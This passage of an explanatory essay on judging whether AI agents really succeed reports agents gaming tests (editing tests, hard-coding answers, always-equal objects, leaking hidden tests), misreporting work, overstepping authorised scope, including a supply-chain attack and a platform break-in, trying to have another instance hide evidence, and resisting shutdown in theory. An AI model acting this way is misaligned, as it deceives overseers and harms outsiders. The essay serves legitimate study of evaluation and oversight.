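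They estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and that checking the agent's beliefs against the environment could have caught it in 43%. Nobody reran the agents with these checks, so both figures are judgements about what might have happened. A language model did all the annotation, and no human checked its reliability.

Proxy State-Based Evaluation uses the record in place of a database. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, developed it at the payments company PayPal to avoid the cost of building a realistic environment. They point out that AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. In their method, language models do most of the work:

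1. A scenario file gives the user's goal, the initial facts about the user and the system, the expected final state, and how the agent should behave.
2. The agent talks to a model that plays the user and sends requests to models that play the company's tools.
3. After each request, another model, the state tracker, reads the record so far and infers the current state. A lookup changes nothing. A request such as "add $200 to balance" changes the state only if the tool's reply reports success.
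4. A judge compares the final inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario file.

The state tracker rereads the full record each time instead of updating its previous answer, which gives it a chance to correct earlier mistakes. If it updated its previous answer and was right 92% of the time at each step, with independent errors that were never corrected, its state would still be right after five steps only 66% of the time.

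The figure of 92% comes from a test in which three people checked 50 inferred states. For the final verdicts, Chuang and colleagues report agreement above 90% between the judge and two experts. On whether the agent had completed the goal, which is the relevant question for a benchmark of task success, the judge and both experts all agreed in only 82.7% of cases. On each of the other two questions, whether the simulated tools had made things up and whether the simulated user had, they agreed in 94.7% of cases. The average of the three figures is 90.7%, which may be the source of the reported agreement above 90%.

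The method seems better at ranking agents than at measuring how often they succeed. When Chuang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, success rates were 5 to 12 points lower, but the ranking of the five agents stayed the same. It also stayed the same when Gemini simulated the user and the tools as well.

The main risk is that the record can be wrong. This matters less within the benchmark, because the simulated tools take their answers from the inferred state and there is no separate database for the record to contradict. In a real calendar, a server may reply "saved" and then lose the change, or a colleague may move the review without the agent's record showing it. In the browser experiments where the agent received a forged success message, a state tracker following the same rule would have recorded the return as complete. An inferred state can organise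 the evidence, but it cannot correct a false reply unless something else in the record contradicts the reply. A developer applying the method to a live system should therefore have the agent, or preferably the verifier, look up the result again after every important change.

### Goals about the world and goals about sensors

In the examples so far, the evidence has mostly been wrong by accident. If an agent chooses its actions for their effect on the evidence, the evidence becomes less reliable as the agent becomes more capable. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the underlying problem as the difference between environmental goals, which concern the state of the world, and goals defined by sensory data. In the calendar task, "the review is on Friday" is an environmental goal and "the screen shows the review on Friday" is a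 sensory one. An agent could achieve the sensory goal by editing how the page appears in the browser, without moving the review.

Their example is a system that should put food in a room. To train it, people place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings, or press a button whenever they see food. Suppose the system puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricks the person into pressing the button. All the readings are the same as for a real sandwich, so the training data gives no way to tell the two apart. The page *environmental goals* on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, makes the same point with an agent that should put one apricot on a plate.

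Adding more sensors makes deception harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this will keep working against highly capable systems. They would rather have a system that gives a low value to fooling all the sensors, even if it could. Their tentative proposal assumes that the system has learned a model of the world and that people can identify one state g in which there is certainly a sandwich, for instance because someone has just put one there. The system then represents each state s by a short list of numbers, φ(s), and values states by how close they are to g:

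U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖.

φ must place the real sandwich close to g and the fake one far from it. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing a φ that helps to predict future observations. The two states look the same now, but if the system moved the camera, it would see that the fake is flat. A φ that predicts this must represent the two states differently.

They then give a counterexample to their own proposal. The system could unplug its sensors and connect them to a simulated world, called a delusion box, which responds to every action as a room with a real sandwich would. Moving the camera would then not expose the simulation. Since the delusion box and the real room would produce the same future observations, φ may treat the two states as the same.

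Their possible remedy is to consider the past as well. Just before entering the delusion box, the system could still have looked and found no sandwich, so φ should place that earlier state far from g. If φ can change only a little from one moment to the next, the state inside the box must also be far from g. They present this as an idea to explore. One difficulty is that many ordinary changes are sudden too. An agent moves the budget review with a single click, and a representation that can change only slowly might not reflect the move.

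Another approach is to have people approve each action, instead of letting the agent plan to maximize overall approval. *Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses such approval-directed agents and notes that their learned models of human approval may not be trustworthy, and that they may be unable to compete with agents that plan ahead. The calendar's owner could refuse to approve "edit how the page appears", but only if she understood what the action would do, and a capable agent may propose actions that nobody understands.

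### Finding out what a model knows

In that situation, the agent may have the information the owner lacks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report such information. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond, with a camera and many devices that only an AI can operate. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Such a sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the AI's model must somehow represent the tampering, even though no person watching the video could notice it.

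The natural solution is to add a "reporter", a component that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. But at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and expresses it in human terms.
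- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

The two disagree only when people would be wrong, and the training data contain no such cases. If people do mislabel some of the data, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. A vault AI whose plans are checked by a human simulator would again have a reason to choose plans that fool people.

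Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where that method could produce a bad reporter. The table summarises several rounds.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened | The reporter simulates a more thorough person, who detects every trick humans could think of but misses those that depend on facts no human knows |
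| AI assistants help people to understand more of the world | Training may give the predictor knowledge more cheaply than assistants can explain it |
| Penalise complicated reporters | If the predictor's model of the world is large and very unlike ours, translating it may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalise reporters that need a lot of computation | Translating a huge model may also take longer than simulating a person |
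| Penalise reporters that rely on the predictor's last steps, such as the finished video | The predictor may establish what people will believe before it establishes what is true |
| Penalise answers that are inconsistent across similar cases | The reporter could learn to make its false answers consistent |

The least obvious counterexample concerns the predictor's last steps. The penalty should favour the direct translator, which can stop as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, whereas a human simulator needs the whole video. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft may or may not happen. A reporter that stops at the first sufficient reason to say "safe" would answer early and incorrectly.

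Penalising computation seemed more promising to them than penalising complexity. The predictor has already mostly worked out what happened, and a direct translator could reuse that work, while a human simulator has to reason from the video again. The advantage would be large only if the training cases were hard enough that this reasoning took a lot of computation. They could not say how to guarantee that the cases would be that hard.

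These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a method after a single plausible failure, however unlikely, because they want one that would still work for systems far more capable than people. They also restrict the problem to clear cases, in which the model understands the question and its answer is plainly wrong. An ordinary developer might reasonably use a method that fails this test, provided somebody can still check a sample of its answers. The calendar's owner doesn't need any of these methods as long as she can open the calendar on another device.

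### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes part of this problem testable. It concerns AI systems that manipulate several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result. The paper introduces four text datasets for language models. Each example comes with several measurements that should indicate whether some outcome occurred, and a model has already learned to predict these measurements accurately.

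In the trusted group of examples, overseers understand the actions and their effects well enough to rule out tampering. In the larger, untrusted group, tampering sometimes happened, but the overseers don't know when. The task is to determine which examples with all-positive measurements are real successes. Because the measurements are the same in all of these examples, a detector has to use other information, such as differences in how the model represents real successes and tampering.

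Roger and colleagues concluded that both the detection techniques and the datasets left considerable room for improvement. The method also needs a trusted group of examples to learn from. For a calendar agent, the measurements could be the screen, a confirmation email and the server's reply, and the trusted group could be attempts whose results somebody had checked in the server's own data. A detector could learn from these what a real move looks like and then examine attempts on calendars that nobody can check. It might still miss tampering that resembles a real move, or reject honest attempts that succeeded in a way not included in the trusted group, such as moving the review by replying to the original invitation.

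## What happens when an agent optimises for the criterion

An agent *games the criterion* when it passes the test of success without bringing about the change the test is meant to detect, for example by tampering with measurements. A gamed attempt passes just as a real success does, so a developer can't tell them apart from the score. The score also doesn't show why the agent went wrong, which the developer needs to know before deciding what to fix.

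### Three failures behind one score

Suppose a checker passes any calendar with an entry called "Budget review" on Friday. The agent adds one at 11:00 that day but leaves the old entry on Monday, so six colleagues now have two meetings. The checker passes the result, and there are at least three possible explanations.

| What went wrong | Why the agent copied the entry | What would help |
|---|---|---|
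| The agent misread the task | It thought the owner wanted a second meeting | A clearer instruction |
| The criterion was wrong | In training, copying took fewer clicks than moving and earned the same reward | A checker that also looks at Monday |
| The agent knew this was not the task | It worked out that the owner wanted one meeting, but also that the checker looked only at Friday | A better checker, and changes to the agent itself |

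The explanations overlap, since a sound checker would have rejected the copy in every case. But a better checker fully solves the problem only in the middle row. An agent that knowingly exploits one gap will probably look for another.

A developer could tell the last two rows apart by repairing the checker and letting the agent read the new code. An agent that copies entries out of habit would keep doing so until the developer retrained it, while one that aims to pass the checker would change its behaviour at once. This test doesn't require a theory of what an agent knows. Redwood Research similarly treats "reward-seeking" as a model of behaviour that helps predict an AI's decisions, and makes no claim about the mechanism inside.

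An agent can also game a test without knowing anything about it. A well-known example comes from the research behind *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour and training rewarded the behaviour they preferred. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The evaluators accepted this, so training reinforced it. Nothing suggests that the hand's controller distinguished grasping from appearing to grasp.

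Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, mentions an even simpler case. A program that evolved electronic circuits by trial and error had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of its circuits used the tracks on the board as a radio, which picked up a signal from the test equipment and played it back. The program had no model of the test and kept this circuit only because it scored well.

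### Tests that only a violation can pass

To study agents that disregard instructions they have understood, researchers need tasks that an agent cannot pass by honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, by changing the tests to contradict the written task description. In one version, a test that required f(2) to be 4 now requires it to be 5. The other version keeps the original test and adds the new one, so f(2) has to be both 4 and 5.

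The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, to stop and explain if the tests are flawed, and not to modify them. Any pass should therefore mean that the agent violated the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats. A language model wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues then checked whether these tests rejected both the original correct repair and an empty one, and dropped any that did not.

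GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered value. The models cheated in four ways:

- They edited the tests.
- They wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer.
- They returned an object that claimed to be equal to anything.
- They counted how often a test called the function and answered differently each time.

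The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

The 54% is better evidence of knowing violations than the 76%. An agent that meets a single odd value might take it as a correction to the description, which would be closer to a misreading, but it is hard to see how an agent could honestly conclude that f(2) is both 4 and 5. Some pairs of tests are less clear. In one of the paper's examples, an error message has to match the name of a missing attribute in one test and the name of the property that used it in the other. A message that mentioned both names would pass both tests, and writing one isn't obviously cheating.

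The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the easier tasks. With contradictory tests on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest. The loosest prompt asked the agent to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which no honest agent could do, so some of the cheating under that prompt was due as much to the instruction as to the agent. On the SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

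Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents then did worse on the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but did not prevent the other three methods of cheating.

The most useful change was probably letting the agent stop. In the main experiments, an agent had to keep working for a fixed number of turns even if it recognised that the task was impossible. When agents could end the attempt by asking for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the change had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the cheating therefore seems to come from giving agents no acceptable way to finish. The calendar's owner should want her agent to be able to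 report that it can't move the review, and the verifier shouldn't score that report below a fake success.

Cheating can be hard to detect afterwards. Language models that reviewed the attempts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the tasks are more realistic and the code is longer and more complex.

### Three scores for one model

ImpossibleBench tested models from 2025. A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated so often in an evaluation published in June 2026 that its score was almost meaningless (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the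 expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

The estimated time horizon depends mainly on what one does with these attempts.

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the rule assumes |
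|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Success requires permitted means |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done equally well on the discarded attempts as on the rest |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | Passing the test is success |

A model's measured time horizon can depend on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It passes three and fails three without cheating, and passes the other four by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four attempts are left out and 70% if they count as successes. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, the model's horizon is below 20 hours under the first rule, exactly 20 under the second and above 20 under the third.

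Counting cheating as success mistakes passing the test for completing the task. Discarding the attempts can bias the result in the model's favour, because a model may well cheat most when the honest route is too hard for it, and the discarded attempts would then be mainly failures. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which explains the very wide interval.

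METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This is the right rule for someone who wants work done by permitted means, but the resulting figure may understate the model's ability, because the model could perhaps have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

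Evaluators have to detect cheating before they can count it as failure or discard it, and undetected cheating would make even the 11.3-hour figure too high. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. That worry has some basis, because the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included the model trying to get another instance to conceal evidence.

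An agent that tries to learn how it is scored can also harm outsiders. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### The cauldron that is never full enough

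An agent can also cause trouble while pursuing exactly what the instruction requires. The standard illustration comes from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom goes on until it has flooded the workshop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use it to argue that a modest goal can lead to unlimited effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, gives the argument in a form that can be set out step by step:

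1. The broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise.
2. The broom chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. Because utility is either 1 or 0, its expected value equals the probability that the cauldron is full.
3. This probability never reaches exactly 1. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broom's camera may be faulty or its memory wrong.
4. Some further action, such as adding another bucket, always raises the probability a little.
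5. Nothing else counts, including the broom's effort and the state of the floor.

The broom can therefore always do better by doing more. In Soares's example, a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will use any leftover resources to become slightly surer.

If asked to move a budget review to Friday, an agent that optimises for the criterion would move it, reload the page to make sure, query the server, write to all six colleagues for confirmation, and perhaps set up a second program to watch the first. The agent would not be gaming the criterion, since the review really would be on Friday. A better verifier would not help, because the agent already has the right condition.

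The argument holds for an ideal maximiser, but premise 2 is doubtful for current agents. Nobody has shown that a language model trained on calendar tasks maximises the probability of anything. On the replica of Fiverr, the agent placed the right order and then a second one. It behaved like the broom, but seemingly because it had never learned to stop. Premise 4 can also fail, because another edit to the calendar might undo the move, just as another bucket might tip the cauldron over. A careful maximiser would then stop editing, but it could still look for safer ways to check.

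### Limiting the effort

Premise 5 is the easiest to change, since a designer can penalise effort. Suppose that after moving the review the agent has a 1% doubt about the result, and that each check halves the doubt. Successive checks then raise the probability of success by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 percentage points. The agent never stops checking if there is no penalty, but a penalty equivalent to 0.1 percentage points per check makes it stop after three.

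The weakness is that the designer has to set a penalty for every kind of effort. If the criterion penalises checking but not asking colleagues, the agent will ask colleagues. If it counts only the agent's own work, the agent can start another program to do that work. Penalties for side effects can cover some of these cases, but the designer then has to choose a baseline and weight, as described earlier.

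A designer could also limit what the agent can do. Yudkowsky suggests in *Limited AGI* that an AI with tasks of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. He names two obstacles. More power helps with almost any goal, so a designer would have to keep the system from seeking it in many different places. A system can also often derive a specific ability from more general ones. For example, denying a calendar agent access to email does little if it can write a program that sends email.

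A deadline limits how long the agent works but not how hard. The broom in the argument already had a deadline and could flood the workshop well before 1 pm. A deadline also doesn't restrict what happens afterwards, such as what the agent's leftover programs do at 2 pm.

*Satisficing* changes premise 2. The agent accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. For example, it might accept any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron. Extra effort doesn't make a plan more acceptable once it passes the threshold, and Arbital describes this as a properly bounded task. However, flooding the workshop also passes the threshold, so the rule allows the agent to choose a more moderate plan but doesn't require it to.

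Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, extends this objection. An agent that maximises a goal will achieve at least as much of it, on average, as one that satisfices. A satisficer that can rewrite itself can therefore easily meet its threshold by becoming a maximiser. In an example from one of his readers, Sally wants at least nine paperclips on average. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5 and misses her target. If she rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will hold out for ten, so she expects exactly nine and meets her target.

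Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, and that an agent that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine. These are good objections to the title of Armstrong's post. In most cases a satisficer doesn't want to become a maximiser. But it has no reason not to, which may be enough to worry about, because what it does depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. A designer who relies on satisficing has to specify this choice too, for instance by preferring the plan that takes the least effort, which brings back the problem of measuring effort.

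The remaining option is to stop the agent from outside, and Soares explains why this is difficult when the agent is a capable maximiser. The broom has a reason to prevent suspension if it would make the cauldron less likely to be full. If the designer rewards the broom for being suspended whenever someone has pressed a button, the broom has a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. The designer can remove that reason by making both outcomes equally valuable in expectation, but the broom then behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, and it would accept an update that deletes the button's code. In 2017, Soares knew of no method that let people switch the system off, gave it no reason to interfere, and gave it a reason to keep the switch working.

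The calendar's owner has an easier problem, because she can revoke her agent's password. That works as long as the agent can't get another one.

These limits may also make an agent less useful. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses doubt that a mind could match humanity's large achievements in science and engineering without some tenacity. Few people need a tenacious agent to reschedule meetings, but developers are selling agents for much harder work, where giving up at the first obstacle is a serious defect.

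### Authorised means

How an agent gets past an obstacle also matters. Suppose a colleague owns the budget review and the agent has no permission to edit it. The agent finds the colleague's password in an old message, logs in and moves the review to 11:00 on Friday. The agent has made the required change, and comparing the calendars before and after would show no side effects, but the colleague would still be horrified.

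Success therefore needs another condition. Let M be the set of actions that the instruction and the agent's permissions allow. In the notation used for side effects, an attempt succeeds if

Q ⊆ D ⊆ Q ∪ P, and every action in the trajectory is in M.

M has to be separate from P, the set of permitted changes, because an unauthorised action may change nothing. Reading a private message, for example, leaves the calendar unchanged. A verifier can check this condition only from the trajectory or an access log. M can also grow during an attempt, for example if the agent asks the colleague for permission and gets it.

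OpenAI treated this as a separate requirement when it decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

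The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. A single success score hides this trade-off. Rewarding only the finished change favours agents that overstep, while penalising only overstepping favours agents that give up. Reporting overstepping and giving up separately shows which way a new model has moved, although the tension remains.

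The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, the earlier released model, is mixed. OpenAI's own safety overview found that it stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulated security exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by corrupting software the target depends on.

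The two findings need not conflict, because an agent may respect its limits on most tasks and break them when an attack would help. The institute also ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have suspected that the targets were not real. In that case the attacks would be less alarming, but still unauthorised.

Its most relevant finding is that GPT-6 Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some tests, the instructions had stated that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. Because the agent had recognised that the action was out of scope, clearer wording would probably not have been enough. A developer who can enforce M directly, by withholding passwords and blocking network access, should do so and treat the agent's compliance as a second line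 of defence.

### Are bounded instructions a safer aim?

Some researchers think developers of very capable AI should aim for systems that carry out limited instructions, rather than systems that pursue human values on their own initiative. Yudkowsky argues this because limited tasks may need only limited power. He would prefer a system that never runs a dangerous search to one that runs it and has to return the right answer. Soares also recommends starting with goals of limited scope instead of trying to "solve" all of morality.

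Seth Herd defends the related aim of making instruction-following the central goal of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) still considers this easier and more likely than giving such systems human values, though he had become less confident that it would be easy. He also thinks it is the main target developers are pursuing.

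A good argument for this position is that mistakes are easier to correct when an agent follows instructions. If the agent moves the wrong review, the owner can fix the error before giving the next instruction, and if the agent is unsure, it can ask her. A system that acts on a slightly wrong picture of her values might not give her a chance to correct it.

One critic, commenting on Herd's post, sees instruction following as an attempt to avoid the difficulty of specifying values, and doubts that it works. The doubt is partly justified, because an agent that books the first free hour on Friday has to know that the owner doesn't want midnight, and no list of such preferences could be complete. But the agent needs to know only the preferences that bear on the task, and it can ask about any it doesn't know. Moving a meeting requires much less knowledge of what people value than deciding how to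 improve their lives.

A more serious objection is that a system can understand an instruction without following it. Soares separates a system's model of the world from its objective, so it may learn exactly what people mean and use that knowledge to pursue something else. He also warns that training can produce a system whose goals match the intended ones during training but diverge in new situations. The agents that edited tests after being told not to, and the one that judged an action out of scope but took it anyway, are consistent with this concern. These cases show that a clear, limited instruction does not yet reliably produce limited behaviour, though they don't show that the models have hidden long-term goals.

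Obedience also carries a risk that better training can't remove, because an agent that reliably follows instructions will follow harmful ones unless something else prevents it. Who is allowed to instruct an agent matters more as the agent becomes more capable.

Limited tasks still seem the safer aim for now. People can check each result and withhold powers the task doesn't need, and both precautions help even if the agent's goals are slightly wrong. But this advantage lasts only while people ask for limited things. Once she trusts the agent, the owner who now says "move the budget review to Friday" may prefer to say "make sure my projects succeed", which is also an instruction but sets no point at which the agent has done enough.
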